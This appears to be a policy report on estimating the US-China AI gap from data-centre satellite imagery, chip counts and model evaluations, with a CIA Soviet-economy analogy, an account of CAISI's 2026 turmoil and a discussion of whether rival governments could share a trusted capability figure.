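A large data centre is easier to find than the chips inside it. It produces so much heat that the cooling equipment usually stands outside or on the roof, near rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centres describes how the group counts the cooling units in satellite images, measures their fans and estimates how much heat they can remove, based on the specifications of hundreds of products. It then calculates

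IT power = heat one unit can remove × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity available to the computers. The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies.

Epoch tested the method on a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, with seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide. The model estimated that the towers could remove 210.5 megawatts (MW) of heat. A permit gives the towers' water flow, which implies 211.7 MW. Most estimates aren't this close. At other sites, where the evidence was less direct, the model's results ranged from 77 to 118 percent of the expected value. Epoch had used this evidence to adjust the model, so it may do worse at new sites. Epoch expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth.

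*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) applies the method to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. Satellite images show four apparently finished buildings with enough rooftop cooling units for 286 MW of IT power. Three were running by August 2026. Part of the evidence is that some images show coloured smears around the cooling fans, which means the blades were turning.

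Cooling shows only how much equipment a building could hold, so Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* multiplies that capacity by 76 percent, the reported share of racks in use in the surrounding district. This gives an estimate of 170 MW for the three buildings. At about 1.5 kW for each chip and its share of the other equipment, that is enough power for 113,000 chips.

Satellite images don't show which chips these are, so Cottier and Bye assume that Huawei installed the models it was selling four months earlier. That gives 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. At 0.76 H100s each, the 910Cs are equivalent to about 80,000 H100s, and the 910Bs bring the total to 81,000.

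| Step | Result | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling on four buildings | 286 MW | The fans' true capacity |
| Three buildings in operation | About 224 MW | Moving fans don't show how busy the computers are |
| Racks in use | 170 MW | The occupancy rate is for the whole district |
| Number of chips | About 113,000 | The chip model is a guess based on sales |
| Computing power | 81,000 H100-equivalents | Top speed on paper may exceed real speed |

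The 90 percent range for the final figure is 36,000 to 141,000. A mistake at the first step can make the result much less accurate. When Epoch mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model's estimate for one building was 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

The estimate is still good enough for a rough comparison. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger. Even the top of Horinger's range is only about an eighth of the estimate for Colossus 2.

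Comparing China and the United States by electricity alone would make China look stronger than it is. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates 199,000 H100-equivalents from 237 MW, so Google gets about 1.8 times as much computing power from each megawatt as Huawei does at Horinger.

### Better records for American sites

In the United States, satellite images are often only part of the evidence. Data centres need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, and the applications list each generator's capacity and sometimes include blueprints. For a site in Abilene, Texas, built for OpenAI, Epoch used six sources of evidence on power, including substations, gas turbines and cooling equipment. The resulting estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

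At Horinger, Epoch relied more on the images, supplemented by Huawei's documents and local government announcements. Substations in China are also often inside buildings, where satellite images can't show them. Evidence for future sites can be even weaker. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a planned site of about one gigawatt but relies on unnamed people rather than on DeepSeek.

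Epoch estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing power, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. Most of the sites in it are American. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch's Chinese data as a lower limit and leaves China out of its chart of planned sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of another such database, found that the United States had about 75 percent of the recorded computing power and China 15 percent. Missing Chinese sites would make China's share look too small. Estimates based on chip sales avoid this problem because they don't depend on locating the sites.

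Other groups analyse satellite images, but outsiders can't always check their work. SemiAnalysis sells its data-centre model to companies, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out. Epoch publishes its methods, but the Federation says they lack detail on how to analyse the images.

### Revenue, usage and hiring

Commercial data are a better guide than chip data to what customers think of a model, but they are a poor measure of capability. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Epoch. That could be because their models are worse, their prices are lower or they are less interested in charging for their models.

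Usage is hard to count because a company can rename an open-weight model and build it into another product. In a 2026 report, the House Homeland Security Committee found that American companies widely use Chinese models but that much of this use is hard to track. The report also says that Chinese developers make heavy losses and get state support, so their low prices don't necessarily mean that their models are cheap to run. Hiring is even weaker evidence, since a company can post job adverts it doesn't intend to fill or recruit without advertising.

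### How well computing power predicts capability

If capability depended only on the computing power used for training, a country's lag would be roughly

lag in years = log(leader's computing power / rival's computing power) / log(yearly growth factor)

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* puts the growth in computing power used to train notable models at a factor of 4.1 a year. If the American and Chinese shares of 72 and 10 percent roughly reflect what each country's developers use for training, American developers use 7.2 times as much, which would put China about 17 months behind. The measured lags for 2026 were mostly three to eight months, which would correspond to a ratio of only 1.4 to 2.6.

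Better training methods explain part of the difference. If they double what developers can achieve with a given amount of computing power every year, and both countries have access to them, the growth factor becomes 8.2 and the predicted lag falls to 11 months. That is close to the 8 to 10 months found on private benchmarks, but the doubling is only an assumption. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes restricting research as well as the size of training runs, arguing that better methods could otherwise keep improving models on the same number of chips.

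A developer can also train its model on a rival's outputs, by asking the stronger model many questions and training its own to give similar answers. This takes much less computing power than working out how to produce such answers independently. The House committee says that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect American models' outputs, and that much of China's apparent progress depends on this. The committee wants to penalise the practice, so it has a reason to stress its importance. Proof that a developer copied outputs also wouldn't show how far behind it would be without them.

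Countries also don't use all their chips to train models. If one country has 10 million chips and uses 80 percent of them to serve customers, it has 2 million left for training and research. A rival with 2 million chips that uses a quarter of them for customers has 1.5 million left. The first country has five times as many chips but only a third more for developing models. Satellite images don't show this split, though engineers are working on ways to check it inside data centres (Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*).

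Software problems should also make China's lag longer than the formula predicts. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, so developers probably get less performance from these chips than their top speed suggests.

Computing power therefore does better on the test of being hard to control than on the tests of tracking capability closely and stably. It can mislead even if every input is accurate, as the Li Keqiang index could when services grew faster than industry. It is a better guide to how many large training runs a country could attempt than to how good the resulting models will be.

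### Faking a data centre and hiding one

China sets official targets for computing power. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) gives the 2025 target as 300 exaflops, or 300 billion billion calculations per second. An official could falsify the result as easily as a GDP figure, so outsiders might want to check it. The target counts 32-bit calculations, while Epoch counts simpler 8-bit ones, and a chip can do many more of those per second. Outsiders who treated the two as the same could reject an accurate figure or accept a false one.

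Faking the satellite evidence would cost far more. Epoch estimates that a data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power: $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities, and $26 billion for servers and networks. At those prices, an empty copy of the four finished buildings at Horinger would cost about $3.4 billion. A bare shell with working fans would cost less, but someone would still have to build it and run the fans.

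Hiding computing power is easier. Developers can spread chips among smaller sites, rent them abroad or use buildings with no obvious cooling equipment outside, such as Amazon's standard data centre, which can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Hiding the cooling equipment gets harder as chips use more power, because the chillers for the largest sites are difficult to conceal (Epoch AI, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*). Falsifying a customs form is easier still, though inspecting the shipment can expose it. According to *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), some American policymakers want chips to report their location.

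These proxies are more useful for detecting a country that exaggerates its computing power than one that conceals it. A site's cooling capacity limits how many chips it can run. The 286 MW estimated from the cooling at Horinger could support about 190,000 chips of the kinds Huawei uses there, or perhaps 270,000 if the estimate is too low by a factor of 1.4. But the known sites give only a lower limit on a whole country's computing power, because others may be missing.

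Satellite images can also reveal a sudden expansion before it affects any benchmark. Workers began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023, 20 months before the first building was running. The site's estimated IT power then rose from 42 MW in June 2025 to 170 MW in August 2026. But satellite images would not show a better training method, which could raise capability just as quickly without new construction.

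## Who can publish AI capability figures that rivals will believe

Satellite images can show how many chips a country could run, but measuring capability requires somebody to test the models. The government offices with the best access to leading models belong to the United States and its allies. Their figures may be accurate, but Beijing has little reason to trust them. The US government was in a similar position during the Cold War, when it spent decades estimating Soviet output.

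### How the CIA estimated Soviet output

The Soviet Union published growth rates that few Western economists believed, so the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) compiled its own accounts of the Soviet economy. The CIA's *Watching the Bear*, a history of this work, describes an early attempt to add up Soviet spending in current prices and then remove inflation. It mostly failed, and analysts turned to estimating real output directly:

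growth of total output = sum of (each sector's weight × growth of its output)

Suppose industry has a weight of 40 percent and grows by 3 percent, farming has 20 percent and shrinks by 1 percent, and everything else has 40 percent and grows by 2 percent. Total growth is 1.2 − 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.8 percent. Much of the data still came from Soviet publications, but analysts relied more on quantities, such as tonnes of steel, than on official totals in roubles. They reasoned that the Soviet government needed roughly accurate quantities to run its plan.

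Comparing the size of the two economies also required rouble-dollar price ratios, which were harder to get right. An analyst who values a Soviet car at the price of an American car of the same size overstates Soviet output if the Soviet car keeps breaking down.

Critics attacked the CIA's estimates of the Soviet economy from both sides. In the 1970s, hawks complained that the agency understated the burden of Soviet military spending, and in 1976 it roughly doubled its estimate of the share of output that went to defence. By 1990 the main complaint was that it had overstated the size of the Soviet economy. The CIA put Soviet output at about half of America's, while some Soviet economists put it at less than a third. *Le stime economiche della CIA e l'imprevedibile fine dell'URSS* (Segreto, 2020) traces the argument this started in Washington. The Russian economist Grigorii Khanin thought that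 even the CIA's growth rates were too high, although they were far below the official Soviet ones.

When the Soviet archives opened, researchers found no second, honest set of production figures that the CIA had missed. Maddison (1998), in *Measuring the Performance of a Communist Command Economy*, found considerable merit in the CIA's work, especially on growth rates. The National Interest's *The CIA Vindicated* defends the agency but concedes that the CIA sought "false precision" when it tried to distinguish 2.0 percent growth from 2.5 percent. It also reports that Henry Rowen, who chaired the National Intelligence Council in the early 1980s, urged analysts to look at shortages and unsold shoddy goods, which still counted as output.

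The CIA was an interested party, but its growth estimates were much better than the official ones. Their quality did little to protect the work, which ended in 1991. Maddison blames this partly on unduly harsh criticism and partly on the work's fading political relevance. AI comparisons may be harder still, because a capability gap is a difference in levels, and the CIA estimated levels less successfully than growth.

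### CAISI's unsettled year

CAISI had two directors between April and July 2026 and has had no permanent one since. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, but Burns was out after four days. The White House forced the removal after realising that Burns had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. The administration was then in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of the company's models. The department's account, reported in Mitchell (2026), *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, was that it picked Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, while Burns was still going through onboarding.

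In May the US government announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the Commerce Department soon removed its web page about the agreements without explanation.

Then CAISI lost control over what it could publish. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a classified process for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models. It put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge, and let the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share results with developers and researchers. A week later The Wall Street Journal reported, from unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. According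 to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the instruction came amid concern that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction.

Members of both parties objected. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross on 30 June asking him to let CAISI publish as much as possible. In the letter, included in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he praises CAISI for showing how Chinese models compare with American ones and for helping businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. That is a reasonable defence to make to American officials, but it wouldn't persuade the Chinese government to trust CAISI's figures.

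Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August to ask why both directors had gone and why officials had blocked reports. In the letter, released by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), he also cited reports that CAISI had dropped findings on censorship and Communist Party talking points from its latest evaluations, and asked about the omission. Under the administration's own AI plan, CAISI was supposed to test Chinese models for both and publish the results where appropriate.

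Fall had resigned by then, after about three months. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes a department spokesperson saying that Arvind Raman, who runs CAISI's parent institute, NIST, would be acting director. In the autumn the government renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (*Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*, Open Magazine, 2026).

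ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two anonymous former officials. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others think that closeness to the president might bring it more money. The story doesn't report that anyone has altered a finding.

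It goes too far in saying that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". CAISI (2026) released its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 17 July, five weeks after the reported order. A joint report with the UK on Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed six days later. On 17 September the centre published an assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking abilities, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. All three reports are about Chinese models. NIST's list of the centre's announcements shows no equivalent report on an American model since June, so the pause may have applied only to American models.

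### Withholding a figure and falsifying one

An office that keeps a result secret hasn't reported a wrong number, so it hasn't manipulated the result in the sense used for Greek deficits. The security argument for secrecy is also plausible, since a detailed report on which model is best at breaking into web browsers would help criminals choose one. But that argument doesn't justify hiding mathematics scores, which a pause on all public reports would also cover.

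The office could still mislead readers by withholding only some of its results. Suppose it tests six Chinese models and finds that they lag by 3, 4, 5, 8, 9 and 10 months, an average of 6.5. If it publishes only the three longest lags, the public average is 9 months, though every published figure is correct. Outsiders could not detect the omission unless the office also published a list of every model it had tested. There is no evidence that CAISI has done this, but the reported order gave political officials the power to make it do so.

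Officials can also change how people interpret an accurate figure. According to NIST, Lutnick used CAISI's 2025 DeepSeek evaluation to proclaim American dominance, credited Trump's AI plan, and described the work as a test of "American vs. adversary AI". The evaluation compared particular models, so it couldn't support his warning against foreign AI in general. Khanna similarly cited experts who put China three to six months behind as a reason to appoint a director quickly.

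The centre's mission makes it harder for the centre to claim neutrality. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its tasks as assessing "adversary" systems, representing American interests abroad and helping to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests the centre may have a political agenda, because CAISI's May report showed a widening gap while independent measurements showed a roughly constant one. CAISI's choice of tests could explain the difference without any bias, but a reader in Beijing wouldn't have to accept that explanation.

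### The joint test of Kimi K3

A second government's involvement might make a figure more credible. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3 together and published the results on 23 July, a week after Moonshot released the model. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two hacking tests. One, ExploitBench from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets in turning each into an attack. The other is a simulated company network with a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

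| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| ExploitBench tasks that ended in full control of the target | Not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in 10 attempts | Not stated | 1 | 6 and 7 |

The gap is large on both tests, so the ranking is probably right, but the exact size of the gap is less certain. A model with a true success rate of 30 percent would succeed at most once in ten attempts about 15 percent of the time. The testers estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, and the simulated network had no defenders. They also ran fewer tests than usual because of how the model was hosted. Moonshot hadn't yet released the weights, so the testers may have wanted to avoid sending private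 tasks through outside servers.

The choice of ExploitBench adds more credibility than Britain's involvement does. Britain is an American ally, so its agreement does little to persuade Beijing. But ExploitBench is public, and Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights within days, so a Chinese laboratory could rerun the test and publish its own score if it differed.

It couldn't do the same for the American models because, as in the GLM-5.2 assessment, the testers used versions without the outer safeguards, and the public can't get those versions. Outsiders can therefore check only the Chinese half of the comparison.

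### Who else could publish

Britain's institute has far more money than its American counterpart, CAISI. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's. Transformer gives a ratio of almost six to one, counting a loan that brings CAISI's budget to about $15 million this year. The UK institute also has more than three times the staff. Documents that OpenAI and Anthropic released with recent models list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none that CAISI found.

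Epoch AI is a nonprofit that depends mainly on donations and mostly tests models after their release. Its distance from governments is useful, and its results don't always confirm what developers report. Anthropic's tests suggest that AI progress sped up with its Mythos models, but as of August 2026 Epoch's tests showed no speed-up, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual report, mostly collects results from other testers, so it repeats their errors.

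China's best-established regular AI tests come from CAICT, a research academy under the industry ministry. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* calls CAICT's evaluation the "clear standout" among three Chinese safety evaluations for its regular updates, partly because an industry alliance helps CAICT recruit companies. But these tests measure safety and don't produce a figure for China's position relative to the United States.

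| Publisher | Main funding | Access to models | Who could apply pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | US government | American models before release, by voluntary agreement | The White House and the Commerce Department |
| UK AISI | UK government | American models before release, by voluntary agreement | UK ministers, and developers who can end access |
| Epoch AI | Donations | Mostly released models | Donors and AI companies |
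| AI Index | Stanford and sponsors | Mostly other testers' results | Sponsors |
| CAICT | Chinese government | Chinese models, through an industry alliance | The ministry above it |

The publishers with the best access depend on a government and on the companies they test, while more independent publishers have less access. No publisher on the list can examine unreleased models from both countries.

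Several publishers testing the same released model can partly make up for this. CAISI found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and UK AISI found the same on its short tasks. Irregular, a private testing firm, placed the model in a similar range but found it less reliable (*Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*). On 30 October, Japan's AI safety institute published a test of GLM-5.3, which found the model more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

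### Could rivals share an indicator?

Washington and Beijing could go further and agree on a single figure. The argument for this holds only if both countries would gain from a common figure, testers could produce it without exposing secrets, each side could detect cheating by the other, and the publisher could be independent of both.

A figure that both governments accepted could prevent serious mistakes. If American officials believe that their lead is two months when it is really eight, they may let developers skip safety tests to stay ahead. Chinese officials who overestimate the gap may take similar risks to catch up. But each government might prefer to keep the other uncertain. Washington could also use an accurate estimate of the gap to judge whether its chip restrictions were working, and Beijing has no reason to help with that. Even IFP's report, which recommends preparing verification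 measures with China, also recommends extending the American lead.

The two countries' interests overlap more on dangerous abilities than on rank. Neither wants criminals to have a model that can attack a company network unaided, and testing a model for that ability doesn't require agreement on who is ahead.

Secrecy is partly a technical problem. CAISI has an agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops ways to use data without seeing it. In principle, a tester could load private tasks and a developer could load a private model onto the same secured computer, which would release only the score. Both sides would have to trust whoever built the computer. The score may be sensitive too. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the June order classified its hacking benchmark because published thresholds could reveal information about the government's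 own cyber operations.

Anyone can rerun a public test on an open-weight model, so a developer who exaggerates its score risks being caught. But no such test will reveal a stronger model that a developer is keeping private. IFP wants a new consortium to build test hardware, run prize competitions and coordinate the construction of one data centre where outsiders could verify what the chips were doing. It also wants intelligence agencies to monitor foreign computing power without the other side's help. These proposals are sensible, but the need for them suggests that reliable verification is still some way off.

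The last premise, that the publisher is protected, is the weakest. Several American proposals would give testers more independence at home. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI into law and raise its budget to $20 million, and a broader draft bill would authorise $100 million for CAISI and move it out of NIST. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators, so that developers no longer choose who checks their safety claims. These changes might help an American tester resist pressure from the White House, but they would not make it neutral between America and China.

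Europe's solution would be hard to apply to the United States and China, because Eurostat's audits and the EU's fines rest on a treaty and a court that the member states accepted. The two countries have no common court or budget, and either could leave an agreement when it disliked a result. An international organisation might not be more reliable, since the World Bank changed its business ranking after Chinese complaints. The international network of AI safety institutes isn't neutral either, because it left China out when it began in 2024.

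For now, the two governments seem unable to agree on a figure for how far one country's AI lags behind the other's. Separate tests of the same open models are feasible, because they require no common publisher and no disclosure of secrets. Both governments would learn something from them about dangerous abilities that are already public, but little about what either country's developers have not released.

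### What the two governments are discussing

The current talks began with Trump and Xi Jinping's summit in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep advanced models away from "nonstate actors". China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue. After another summit in September, the US announced the dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. In November, Trump said the two sides had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. None of these statements commits either country to a common test or a shared figure.

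*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes modest talks in which officials would regularly exchange methods for testing models and reducing a few specific risks, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and unreliable software in critical infrastructure. Neither side would make its precautions conditional on the other's, and chip exports would stay off the agenda. The paper cites the 2024 affirmation by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, which involved no formal agreement and didn't make either country's restraint depend on the other's.

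Others want more. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, hopes for agreements that constrain China's AI development and modestly limit American capabilities. The analyst Paul Triolo suggests that the governments could define red lines for using AI in cyber operations and military escalation. IFP wants them to write joint guidelines for rapid progress in AI and prepare ways to verify compliance.

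Those goals would eventually require measurements that both sides accept, and an exchange of methods might never produce them. But the modest approach has an advantage that its supporters don't mention. If chip exports or limits on training depended on a capability score, both governments would have a reason to distort it, as Greece had with its deficit. Two laboratories that compare how they run ExploitBench have much less to gain from a false result. Comparing methods first would also show how closely their scores agree on the same model before anyone relied on them.

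Even an exchange of methods needs the right people. At the first official talks, in Geneva in May 2024, the American team was full of technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. MacCarthy and Schonander say this is why the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Asia Society finds the same mismatch inside each government, where the people with authority are not the ones who know how to test models. China still has no evaluator with clear authority. The United States has CAISI, but Asia Society thinks it would be an awkward counterpart for Beijing because its expertise is tied to American assessments of Chinese companies' models.
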